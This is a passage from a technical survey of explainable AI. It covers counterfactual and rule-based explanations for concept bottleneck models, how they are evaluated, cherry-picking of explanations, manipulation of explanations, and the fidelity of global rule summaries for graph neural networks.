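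| Plausibility | overlap between the generated concept combinations and the real ones | 10 generated, 20 real, 6 in both: 6/24 = 0.25 |
| Diversity | distinct counterfactuals divided by distinct combinations in training | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Time | time needed to generate the counterfactuals | 2 seconds |

They call the plausibility measure "intersection over union" but give no formula. The example uses the most natural reading, in which the measure compares two sets of combinations.

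"Proximity" is ambiguous in this field, but it more often means closeness to the original input. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which explains why a classifier labels a photograph as private, uses the word in that sense. It also checks for "explanation collapse", where a method gives much the same explanation for every image.

To judge sparsity, Dominici and colleagues compare the average number of changed concepts with a reference value:

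Δ-sparsity = | optimal sparsity − sparsity |

The reference value is the average number of concepts that differ between a test image and the real example of a randomly chosen class that is closest to it in concepts. If that average is 4 and a method changes 6 concepts on average, its Δ-sparsity is 2. A method that changes only 2 concepts also scores 2, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. A good score therefore means that a method changes about as many concepts as differ between these real examples, which can be more than are needed to change the model's prediction.

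### Why no counterfactual is best on every measure

The counterfactual with the fewest changes can be a combination of concepts that makes no sense. In a task called MNIST addition, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The model has 20 concepts, ten for each digit, such as "the first digit is 0". Suppose the digits are 3 and 5, and a user asks why the sum is not 9. Replacing the 3 with a 4 takes two flips, turning "the first digit is 3" off and "the first digit is 4" on. Turning on "the first digit is 4" alone takes one flip and might be enough to change the prediction, but the first digit would then be both a 3 and a 4.

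There is a choice even among sensible answers, because ten pairs of digits add up to 9. Two pairs, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, need two flips each, and the other eight need four. Sparsity narrows the ten pairs to two but gives no reason to prefer one of those two over the other.

A method can also do well on some measures trivially. If it returned the digits 9 and 0 for every request for "9", its counterfactuals would be valid and plausible, but they would have no diversity and would often change more concepts than necessary.

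For features with more than two values, changing the fewest features can conflict with staying close to the original input. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant. These are two of the changes that would lead to approval:

| | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
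|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | female | temporary | 30 | | |
| Option A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Option B | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Distance here means straight-line distance, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. Option A changes fewer features, while option B is slightly closer. The bank could reasonably rank the options by either measure, but the applicant learns that her gender affected the decision only if the bank prefers fewer changes.

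### Training a model to generate its own counterfactuals

A search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed has to start from scratch for every input. Dominici and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead train a model, the counterfactual concept bottleneck model (CF-CBM), to generate counterfactuals directly.

CF-CBM adds a latent variable z, a list of hidden numbers, between the image and the concepts. A neural network maps the image x to a normal distribution over z. A concept predictor then computes the concepts from z, and a linear task predictor computes the class from the concepts.

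The model produces a counterfactual from a second latent variable, z′. Another network computes the distribution of z′ from z, the predicted concepts, the predicted class, and the class y′ the user requests. The same concept predictor then turns z′ into counterfactual concepts c′, and the same task predictor computes their class.

CF-CBM uses the latent variables z and z′ to learn which concepts go together, so it can predict each concept separately given their values. Treating the concepts as unrelated would often be unrealistic, and a table with a probability for every combination of concepts would be far too large for the bird task.

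Nobody has to label the correct counterfactual for an image. During training, the program picks y′ at random for each image, as if a user had asked for that class. It then adjusts the networks to increase three rewards and reduce four penalties:

| Term | Purpose | Weight for birds |
|---|---|---|
| reward: log-probability of the true concepts, given z | predict the concepts correctly | 1.0 |
| reward: log-probability of the true class, given the concepts | predict the class correctly | 0.1 |
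| reward: log-probability of y′, given c′ | make the counterfactual reach the requested class | 0.02 |
| penalty: KL between the distribution of z and a fixed bell curve | keep the hidden numbers in a regular range | 0.2 |
| penalty: KL between the distribution of z′ and a prediction of z′ made without y′ | keep the requested class from moving z′ too far | 0.2 |
| penalty: KL between the distributions of z and z′ | keep the counterfactual close to the original | 0.2 |
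| penalty: KL between the fixed bell curve and the prediction of z′ made without y′ | keep the starting assumptions about z and z′ similar | 0.2 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical. For two bell curves of the same width σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

The reward for reaching y′ and the penalty for moving z′ away from z correspond to the two terms in Wachter and colleagues' search. However, CF-CBM measures distance between hidden representations instead of counting flipped concepts, and it learns one general way to balance the terms instead of solving the problem separately for each image. A counterfactual can therefore change more concepts than necessary. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike exact methods, CF-CBM can't guarantee the best counterfactual.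 It also needs concept labels for training, which they suggest language models could help supply.

After training, users can choose between two modes. In "best bet" mode, the model takes the most probable z′ and returns a single counterfactual. In "multiverse" mode, it samples z′ several times and may return several different ones. For the X-ray at the start of this section, "best bet" mode would return at most one of the two equally small changes, while "multiverse" mode could return both.

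### How CF-CBM compares with a separate search

Dominici and colleagues compared CF-CBM with four existing counterfactual generators, each added to a standard CBM. The generators normally change input features such as income, but here they changed concepts.

BayCon samples possible changes and uses the results to decide where to look next. C-CHVAE, VAE-CF and VCNet rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a few hidden numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. C-CHVAE keeps adjusting these numbers until the predicted class changes. VAE-CF also accounts for the model's predictions, and VCNet accounts for the requested class.

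The comparison used three image datasets. In dSprites, the model has seven concepts for simple shapes and colours, and it predicts whether an image contains a square or a heart. MNIST addition has 20 concepts and 19 possible sums. The bird dataset, CUB, has 118 concepts and 200 species. CF-CBM predicted classes about as well as a standard CBM, though slightly less well on CUB. The table shows validity in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

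| Method | dSprites | MNIST addition | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM + BayCon | 100.0 | 94.6 | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| CBM + C-CHVAE | 98.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 | 90.6 |
| CBM + VAE-CF | 100.0 | 82.0 | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| CBM + VCNet | 100.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| CF-CBM | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

CF-CBM leads mostly because it is consistent across the two datasets. It is less than two points ahead of C-CHVAE on MNIST addition and less than four points ahead of VAE-CF on CUB, but each of those methods does much worse on the other dataset.

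An invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model, but it is easy to catch in a concept-based model because a program can run the task predictor on the proposed concepts and discard any counterfactual that doesn't reach the requested class. With this check, BayCon's 66.2% validity on CUB would mean that about a third of requests get no answer.

Dominici and colleagues plot the other measures in pairs, because a method can easily do well on one at the expense of another. CF-CBM is best or close to best on sparsity on all three datasets, and its counterfactuals stay close to the training data. Every other method produces counterfactuals far from the training data on at least one dataset. On dSprites, CF-CBM's plausibility is 25 percentage points higher than that of BayCon and VCNet, and its counterfactuals are three times as varied.

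BayCon and C-CHVAE, which search step by step, are the slowest methods, taking more than a minute on dSprites and up to a few hours on CUB. CF-CBM takes less than a second on dSprites and a few seconds on CUB, similar to VAE-CF and VCNet. All these times come from a laptop without a separate graphics processor.

The comparison leaves out exact solvers, which can prove they have found the smallest change. They are well suited to this case because CF-CBM's task predictor is linear and its concepts are yes-or-no. Without an exact solver in the comparison, it's hard to know how far CF-CBM falls short of the smallest change in exchange for its speed.

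The joint training also changes the model that the counterfactuals describe. CF-CBM relies on fewer concepts than a standard CBM, and in one experiment it made little use of a misleading colour that the standard model used. A hospital that replaced its CBM with a CF-CBM would get counterfactuals that describe the new model and might not hold for the old one.

### From a corrected class to corrected concepts

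A radiologist can correct a concept and have the model recompute the class. CF-CBM also supports the reverse, where a user who knows that the predicted class is wrong supplies the right one as y′, and the counterfactual suggests which concepts the model may have predicted wrongly. Dominici and colleagues call this a task-driven intervention. In their example, recognising that a patient has Parkinson's disease may be easier than working out which genetic pathways are involved.

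To compare CF-CBM with other methods, researchers flipped some predicted concepts at random, gave each method the true class, and checked the concepts it suggested against the true ones. CF-CBM's suggestions were up to 78 percentage points more accurate than those of the other methods.

The more the class reveals about the concepts, the less impressive this is. In the version of the bird data that Koh and colleagues prepared, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so looking up the species in a table of concepts would give perfect corrections. MNIST addition is a harder test because a sum of 9 fits ten pairs of digits, so the model has to use the image to choose among them.

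### Who decides which explanation to show?

Different methods often give different explanations for the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset, and their explanations varied widely. Whoever provides the explanation can choose the most convenient one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explaining decisions by highlighting a few features gives decision makers unchecked power.

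Hinns and colleagues define this kind of cherry-picking for a provider that has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a stated rule for ranking their results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the rule the provider really uses. In the loan example, a bank cherry-picks if it ranks explanations by the number of changed features but shows option B.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a provider picked a counterfactual explanation to suit itself, because the provider can look at all the explanations first and then announce a rule that favours the one it wants. For example, if the explanation a bank prefers is also the closest to the applicant's current data, the bank can say that it ranks explanations by distance.

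Hinns and colleagues give the example of an auditor who checks a provider's explanations on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. The provider claims to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoids any that involve sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations look consistent with the claim. The auditor has to check 100 before finding eight that are worse than an available alternative.

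Random variation also makes cherry-picking harder to detect. DiCE, the generator in these experiments, swaps random features with values from other people until the prediction changes, so its results depend on the random seed. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so an auditor who looks only at the number of changes may see nothing suspicious. Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

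All these examples use tables of personal data, but concept-level explanations also leave a choice of counterfactuals, partly because a designer can choose the set of concepts. *ConceptCF* (2026) generates counterfactuals for time series, such as sensor readings, with three sets of concepts. Two come from mathematical decompositions of the signal, and the third was chosen to suit people. The same prediction can therefore have a counterfactual for each set. Dominici and colleagues compare the quality of five methods' counterfactuals but don't report how often two methods agree on the same image.

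One remedy is to give people several diverse counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. For a single image, the method by Canizales and colleagues avoids the choice by listing every minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. To summarise a group of images, they count how often each set occurs. They find that a few short explanations cover most of the images, so a complete list can be short enough to read.

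### Do nearly identical inputs get the same explanation?

If two almost identical X-rays get the same grade, a radiologist would expect the same explanation for both. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures how well counterfactuals meet this expectation by perturbing the input slightly, generating a new counterfactual, and calculating its average distance from the original counterfactual.

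Barbiero and colleagues ran a related test on DCR, their model that builds a rule for each input. They added small random changes that left the prediction the same and measured how much the importance of each concept changed, relative to its original size. They repeated this for larger and larger perturbations and reported the area under the resulting curve, where 0 means no change:

| Method | XOR | Trigonometry | Vector | Mutagenicity |
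|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluNet | 0.939 ± 1.301 | 0.110 ± 0.181 | 0.148 ± 0.247 | 0.995 ± 1.480 |
| LIME | 0.984 ± 0.885 | 0.013 ± 0.009 | 0.592 ± 0.534 | 1.900 ± 0.969 |
| DCR | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.165 ± 0.614 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

DCR's explanations hardly change on three of the four datasets. ReluNet does slightly better on Vector, but the difference is tiny compared with the spread. Decision trees and logistic regression score 0 on all four because they use one fixed rule for all inputs.

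The test covers only concept importance, not the counterfactuals that DCR derives from it. In the earlier banana example, "yellow" had a relevance of 0.95 and "round" had 0.90, so DCR flipped "yellow" first. If a slightly different photograph gave 0.92 and 0.93, the importances would be almost the same, but DCR would flip "round" first. Such a swap can happen whenever two concepts have nearly equal relevance.

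The concept encoder is another source of instability. A small change to an image might move a concept's score from 0.51 to 0.49, which turns "present" into "absent" before any search for a counterfactual begins. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits this step by altering regions of retinal photographs and measuring how the concept scores respond. It compares concepts from an image-segmentation model with concepts from a vision-language model. The segmentation model located concepts better, but the vision-language model was more stable under some image artefacts. Reliability also varied between concepts, so the concept named in a counterfactual may be unreliable even when the average is good.

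### Models built to manipulate their explanations

Small changes to an input can also be used to deceive. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) studies generators that start at the original input and improve the counterfactual in small steps, as Wachter and colleagues' method does. Such a search can stop at a point where no small step helps, even if a much closer counterfactual exists elsewhere.

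Slack and colleagues trained neural networks to exploit this. For ordinary inputs, the search finds equally distant counterfactuals for two groups of people, so an auditor concludes that both groups would need similar effort to get a better outcome. But if the model's owner makes the same small change to every input from one group, the search finds a much closer counterfactual for that group. In one illustration, the owner only has to change a man's age by half a year.

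One of their datasets describes US communities, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. The protected group consists of majority-Black communities. The table gives the average distance to a prediction of low risk:

| Generator | Protected group | Other group | Other group after the small change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
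| Sparse version of that method | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototype-guided search | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

On German credit data, which had only 7 usable features instead of 99, the reductions were 1.8- to 2.2-fold. Slack and colleagues' results show a small loss of accuracy in some cases, although they write that the manipulation causes none. For the sparse method, accuracy on the crime data fell from 81.2% to 77.9%.

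They also tried three defences. Adding random noise to the starting point shrank the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, although accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features and using a smaller network also helped, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate.

Concept-based models offer some protection against this attack. A linear task predictor has a single flat boundary between any two classes, so a search can't get stuck in local minima. It also usually has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels. But the concept encoder is still a large neural network, and a manipulated encoder could predict different concepts after a tiny change to the image. CF-CBM's generator is also a neural network, and Dominici and colleagues didn't test how it responds to such changes.

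### Counterfactuals with guarantees

Slack and colleagues called for counterfactuals that are robust to small changes and come with guarantees of optimality. Researchers have since studied several kinds of robustness. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) examined what happens when a person suffers a setback while following a counterfactual's advice. They found that the remaining change is often much larger than the person expected, and sometimes impossible. Including likely setbacks in the search for counterfactuals made this extra change much smaller.

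A counterfactual may no longer hold after the company retrains its model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that give guarantees for this case, and others that return a region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point. But *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that published robustness scores aren't comparable, because each method assumes a different kind of change. For example, a guarantee against small shifts in a model's parameters is weak evidence that a counterfactual will survive retraining. A method can also look robust because it returns counterfactuals only for easy cases or proposes very large changes, so a score should be reported with the share of inputs answered and the distance from the original.

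*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* proposes explanations that come with a guarantee for a fixed model. Each one lists the concepts that must change and those that must stay the same, with a proof that the prediction then changes whatever the values of the other concepts. For the X-ray at the start, one such explanation is that the grade would have been "mild" if the joint space had been normal and calcification had still been absent. Bone spurs don't matter in that case, since the score is −0.5 with them and −2.5 without. Calcification must stay absent because adding it to the bone spurs would raise the score to 0.5.

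In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally changed no more features than those from popular generators. But there is still a choice of which explanation to give, because an equally good one for the same X-ray starts with the bone spurs and leaves the joint space free to vary.

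## What does a global rule summary reveal about a classifier?

Each counterfactual explains a single decision, so a radiologist who wants to learn how a model grades X-rays in general would have to read many of them and find the pattern herself. A global rule summary gives her a pattern directly, as one formula per class. How closely each formula matches the model's decisions depends on how its designers built it.

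### Joining local rules with OR

Some models, such as the one in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), store every rule they can use, so people can inspect them all. DCR builds a new rule for each input, so it has no fixed list to inspect. To summarise a class, Barbiero and colleagues run DCR on the training data and collect its rules. They round each rule so that every concept is plain, negated or left out. Then they join the rules for the class with OR.

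The ripe banana from the earlier example had relevances of 0.95 for "yellow", 0.9 for "round" and 0.1 for "soft". Rounding these removes "soft" and leaves the rule "yellow and not round". If an unripe banana in the training data produces the rule "not round, not yellow and not soft", joining the two rules with OR gives the earlier formula for both ripe and unripe bananas.

Identical rules merge, so thousands of examples can produce a short formula. In XOR, with concepts a and b, the 2,100 training examples reduce to four different rules, two of them for class 1:

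class 1 ⇔ (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b)

This is the exact definition of XOR, which no single AND rule could express. In MNIST addition, the summary for 17 is equally clear:

sum is 17 ⇔ (first is 9 ∧ second is 8) ∨ (first is 8 ∧ second is 9)

DCR calculates with degrees between 0 and 1, so rounding could change some of its answers. Barbiero and colleagues found that, for the rules they list, the rounded version gave a different label from the original in at most 0.02% of cases. This tests the effect of rounding individual rules, but not of joining them.

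### Entropy-based logic explanations

DCR's summaries follow an earlier method from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021). That method's classifier is a neural network that receives only the truth degrees of the concepts, and training encourages it to use few concepts for each class.

Each class has its own first layer. Let γⱼ be the sum of the absolute weights that lead from concept j into that layer. Softmax turns these sums into shares αⱼ. Dividing every share by the largest one gives each concept a score between 0 and 1:

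score of concept j = exp( (γⱼ − largest γ) / τ )

The layer multiplies each concept by its score, and the setting τ controls how quickly the scores fall off. Training also adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal.

Suppose the sums for "banana" are 3 for "yellow", 2.5 for "round" and 1 for "soft", with τ = 1. The scores are then 1, 0.61 and 0.14. Only concepts with a score of at least 0.5 can appear in the formula, so "soft" drops out. But the network still receives "soft" at 14% of its strength, so a concept missing from the formula can still affect a prediction.

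To extract the formula, Barbiero and colleagues run the trained network on a set of examples. They round the selected concepts and the network's output to 0 or 1 and record each example as a row of a truth table. Each row with output 1 becomes an AND formula. They rank these formulas by support, the number of examples each one covers, and add them to the summary with OR as long as this improves its accuracy on validation data. Standard algorithms can then simplify the result, for example from "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

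In the four test tasks, the network predicts whether intensive-care patients recover, whether a country is an electoral democracy, whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and which of 200 species a bird belongs to. The comparison includes decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, a method that builds rules by collecting frequent combinations of features and selecting among them statistically. Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a formula's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Length is the number of terms in the formula.

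| Task | Accuracy (%): network / tree / mining | Length: network / tree / mining | Network's fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 66.9 / 69.2 / 70.6 | 3.5 / 66.6 / 57.7 | 79.1 |
| Democracy | 89.9 / 85.5 / 91.2 | 3.1 / 30.2 / 145.7 | 90.9 |
| Even or odd | 99.6 / 99.7 / 99.8 | 50.0 / 47.5 / 1,352.3 | 99.6 |
| Birds | 95.2 / 89.4 / 96.0 | 3.7 / 45.9 / 8.9 | 99.9 |

The network's formulas are far shorter than the trees' on three tasks. Rule mining is slightly more accurate on all four, but it took about three days on the bird task, compared with three minutes for the network. Trees and mined rule lists need no fidelity figure because their rules are the model. The network's formula is separate from the network, and the two disagree on roughly one in five intensive care patients.

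The formula for even digits has five clauses of ten literals each, the first starting "zero and not one and not two". Since an image shows only one digit, the negations are redundant, and "zero or two or four or six or eight" would do.

### What a reader can learn from the formula

A summary shows which concepts a class depends on. The network's formula for an electoral democracy requires free and fair elections, elected officials and participation by civil society, three of the 82 indices in the data. Its formula for the yellow-headed blackbird requires a yellow forehead and black as the main colour. A political scientist or a birdwatcher can quickly judge whether these criteria are sensible.

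Exceptions appear as additional clauses, such as the one for unripe bananas, or as negated literals. For example, the rule for the red-winged blackbird specifies a black belly and a multicoloured wing, but no white on the wing.

It also helps to read the formulas for different classes side by side. For intensive care, the network's two formulas are

recovers ⇔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

does not recover ⇔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day 1)

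The network selects concepts separately for each class, so a patient can satisfy neither formula or both. For example, a young stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither, while an elderly patient with none of the three diseases but an unusual fluid intake satisfies both.

These formulas describe one trained network, and another training run may produce different ones. Barbiero and colleagues found that the same concepts reappeared over five runs 29% of the time for intensive care, 36% for birds and 46% for democracy.

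A formula may also hold only for the data it came from. The one for the rhinoceros auklet requires a length of 9 to 16 inches and buff legs, which picks it out among the 200 species in the dataset but would fit many birds outside it. In a similar example from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a rejected applicant might learn that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts were on average less than 48 months old. The paper calls this a summary-explanation because it shows a pattern in the predictions and isn't meant to reproduce the model.

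Rules checked only against stored records often fail on new combinations of feature values. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* tested MinSetCover, a method that checks its rules this way. On an income dataset, 97.4% of its rules failed for at least one combination not in the records.

### Finding a suspect rule

For MNIST addition, the DCR paper lists every rule with the number of training examples that produced it. The 10,000 examples produced 101 rules. One hundred of them are correct, one for each pair of digits, and each covers 72 to 137 examples. The remaining rule, which covers a single example, gives 8 as the sum of 3 and 6.

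Anyone who sorts the list by count will find the false rule immediately. If it stays in the summary, it does more damage than its count suggests, because the formula for 8 then also holds for the 89 examples of 3 and 6 that DCR correctly classified as 9.

Finding the error is easy here because each pair of digits occurs about equally often and everyone knows how to add. In medical data, a rule that covers one patient could reflect a mistake or a rare disease. The entropy-based method would probably leave out either kind of rule, since it adds a clause only if it improves validation accuracy. This makes the summary simpler but can hide the unusual cases that a doctor most needs to check.

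### Mutagenicity, where the right rules are unknown

No complete list of correct rules exists for the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, so Barbiero and colleagues instead checked whether DCR's rules contain chemical groups known to be harmful. They report that many rules for the mutagenic class include phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic when combined in one molecule.

This is weak evidence. A toxic substance doesn't necessarily cause mutations. The average rule also contains nearly half of the 30 concepts, so a given group could easily appear in many rules by chance. According to the paper, an appendix lists all the rules, but it contains only pictures of the concepts, so a chemist can't check how the groups enter the rules or what else the rules require.

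*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) reports much shorter formulas for the same dataset. Its method, GLGExplainer, explains an already trained graph neural network. It extracts the parts of each molecule that mattered for the prediction and groups similar parts into concepts. An entropy-based network then learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these concepts.

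For Mutagenicity they used just two concepts, P₀ and P₁. With all literals written out, their formulas amount to

class 0 ⇔ P₁

class 1 ⇔ P₀ ∧ ¬P₁

The formulas match the true labels of 83% of the molecules. They are easy to read, but useful to a chemist only if P₀ and P₁ correspond to recognisable structures. Earlier research links mutagenicity to nitro groups (NO₂) and to three or more fused rings. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found no clear recurring structure in either of GLGExplainer's two concepts.

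A summary can also seem faithful when tested on the explanation method's internal concept scores, yet fail on real molecules. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, point out that such methods usually test their formulas this way, although users see a drawing of a molecular fragment for each concept. When Geng and colleagues applied the rules to the fragments instead, GLGExplainer's formulas agreed with the network on only 39% of molecules. One reason is that a fragment for one class was part of a fragment for the other, so a single molecule could satisfy both formulas. Their own method, LogicXGNN, agreed on 81%.

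### Equal truth values, different rules

Because DCR builds its rules from embeddings, two inputs with the same truth values can get different rules. Suppose a banana and a star fruit are both soft, yellow and not round, but their embeddings differ:

| Fruit | Soft | Round | Yellow | DCR's rule for "banana" | Does this rule hold? | Does "yellow and not round" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
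| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | yellow and not round | yes | yes |
| Star fruit | 1 | 0 | 1 | yellow and round | no | yes |

DCR classifies only the first fruit as a banana. But the summary for "banana" includes "yellow and not round", so it also covers the star fruit. If DCR classified the star fruit with the rule "soft, yellow and not round", the summary for "star fruit" also covers the banana.

A better way of joining the rules would not solve this. Suppose 100 fruits are soft, yellow and not round, and DCR classifies 70 as bananas and 30 as star fruit. A formula over these three concepts must give all 100 the same answer, so it can agree with DCR on at most 70. The information that separates the other 30 is in the embeddings, which the formula does not include.

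Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that "global rules may not perfectly align with the exact reasoning of the model", and say this could matter to users who need a precise understanding of the model's overall behaviour. But they don't report how often the joined formulas disagree with DCR, which would show how serious the problem is.

The entropy-based network has no embeddings, but rounding causes a milder form of the same problem. Truth degrees of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1), even if the network treats them differently. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into several finer ones when this happens.

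### What the rules say about DCR's mistakes

In the Trigonometry task, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The label is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is positive, so h₃ has no effect. If h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, that sign determines the label. If their signs differ, the label depends on which number has the larger absolute value. The designers chose this task because the signs alone don't always determine the label.

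The hidden numbers are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signs of h₁ and h₂ differ in half of all inputs. In that half, the two labels are equally likely. A formula based only on the signs can therefore be right at most 75% of the time.

The DCR paper lists only two rules for this task. If all three signs are positive, the class is 1, and if all three are negative, it is 0. Both rules are correct, although the third sign is unnecessary. But together they cover just a quarter of the inputs and none of the difficult ones. A reader could easily conclude that DCR has found the full definition, especially since the table reports a 0% error rate for both.

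The difficult inputs appear in another table, where Barbiero and colleagues use DCR's rules to explain its mistakes. It contains four mistakes from Trigonometry:

| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | Sign of h₃ | DCR's class | True label | Number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | positive | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| negative | positive | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They write that DCR made these mistakes because the concepts were mispredicted, but the task's definition suggests a simpler explanation. In all four cases, h₁ and h₂ have different signs, so either label is possible even if every concept is correct. For example, with h₁ = −3, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 2, the signs match the first row and h₁ + h₂ = −2, so the true label is 0. With h₁ = −1, h₂ = 3 and h₃ = −2, the signs match the second row and h₁ + h₂ = 2, so the true label is 1.

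The table doesn't give the true signs, so some concepts may have been wrong, but DCR could have made these mistakes even if every concept was right. In all four cases, DCR's class also matches the sign of h₃, which should be irrelevant. Four mistakes are too few to show that DCR relies on h₃, but someone debugging the model should first check whether it does.

The same table contains one mistake from XOR, where both concepts are false and DCR predicts 0, but the label is 1. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that DCR has found a mislabelled example. That is possible, but the encoder could also have mispredicted a concept. The dataset's labels come directly from its concepts, and each concept is true when an input number is above 0.5, so misjudging a number slightly above 0.5 would produce the same result. A mispredicted concept is at least as plausible for this mistake as for those in Trigonometry.

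In both tasks, the rule shows how DCR got from the concepts to the class. To explain an error, a user also needs to know the true concept values and whether the concepts are sufficient for the task.

### Fidelity, coverage and the number of rules

Three measures help to judge a summary. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the summary gives the same class as the model. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule, or a group of rules, applies. The rule count shows how much a person has to read.

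Fidelity measures how well a summary's answers match the model's predictions, while accuracy measures how well they match the true labels. A summary can be accurate for different reasons than the model. *ReasonX* (2026) compares a small decision tree with a tree fitted to the predictions of an XGBoost model. Both trees correctly classify the same person as earning more than $50,000, and both use capital gains, but the first tree also uses age, while the tree that imitates XGBoost uses education.

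A fidelity score can also be misleading. Geng and colleagues tested GraphTrail, another method for explaining graph networks, on BBBP, a dataset about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. GraphTrail gives a formula for only one class and assigns everything that doesn't match it to the other. None of the fragments in its formula was chemically valid, so the formula matched no molecules and every molecule was assigned to the other class. GraphTrail still scored 50%, because it got all of that class right and the score weights both classes equally.

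Within a single method, more rules usually mean higher fidelity. The tree that imitates XGBoost has a fidelity of 92.1%, and *ReasonX* notes that a deeper tree would have higher fidelity but give more complex rules. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts rules from language models trained as classifiers, measures this trade-off directly. For each limit on the number of variables a rule may use, it fits the best rule it can find and measures that rule's fidelity on new inputs.

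A short rule summary can omit one of the combinations of features that put an input in a class. In BAMultiShapes, a dataset of artificial graphs, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. With a tree depth of 5, LogicXGNN found clauses for "house and wheel" and "wheel and grid" but not "house and grid". According to Geng and colleagues, it recovered the complete rule only at depth 10.

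Even their complete rule, "(house and wheel) or (house and grid) or (wheel and grid)", lacks an exception for graphs with all three shapes. The rule holds for those graphs, but Azzolin and colleagues, who created the dataset, put them in class 0.

The choice of concepts can matter more than the number of rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) studies models that classify individual nodes in a graph. One of its datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and the model predicts a paper's topic from the words in it and in nearby papers. For each paper, the AXSGC method finds a minimal set of words that guarantees the prediction. It then fits a decision tree to these sets and reads one rule from each path through the tree.

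The comparison of AXSGC with LogicXGNN uses the same limit on tree depth for both. The last column shows the share of nodes that the ten most widely applicable rules cover.

| Dataset | Fidelity (%): AXSGC / LogicXGNN | Rules: AXSGC / LogicXGNN | Coverage of top ten rules (%): AXSGC / LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 6 / 4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Cora | 90.7 / 78.6 | 77 / 318 | 79.8 / 34.6 |
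| Citeseer | 83.5 / 76.6 | 72 / 445 | 85.5 / 20.4 |
| PubMed | 99.9 / 69.7 | 31 / 153 | 98.8 / 53.4 |

On the three citation networks, AXSGC has higher fidelity and fewer rules. Its summary of Cora is still long, with 77 rules that average eight conditions each, or about 620 conditions in total. But someone who reads only the ten broadest rules learns how the summary treats four-fifths of the papers.

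AXSGC has an important advantage in this comparison because its rules test which words belong to the set that fixes the model's prediction, rather than which words occur in a paper. Computing that set requires the model's prediction, so AXSGC's fidelity partly measures how easily one can guess the predicted class from the words that fix it. For the same reason, nobody can apply the 77 rules to a new paper without first running the model they are supposed to summarise.

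## Can a global explanation be exact and checked before use?

A rule summary is derived from the model afterwards, so it can disagree with the model. If the model predicts with a readable formula, that formula is the global explanation and its fidelity is 100%. A hospital could then check the formula before using the model to grade X-rays.

### Task predictors that explain themselves

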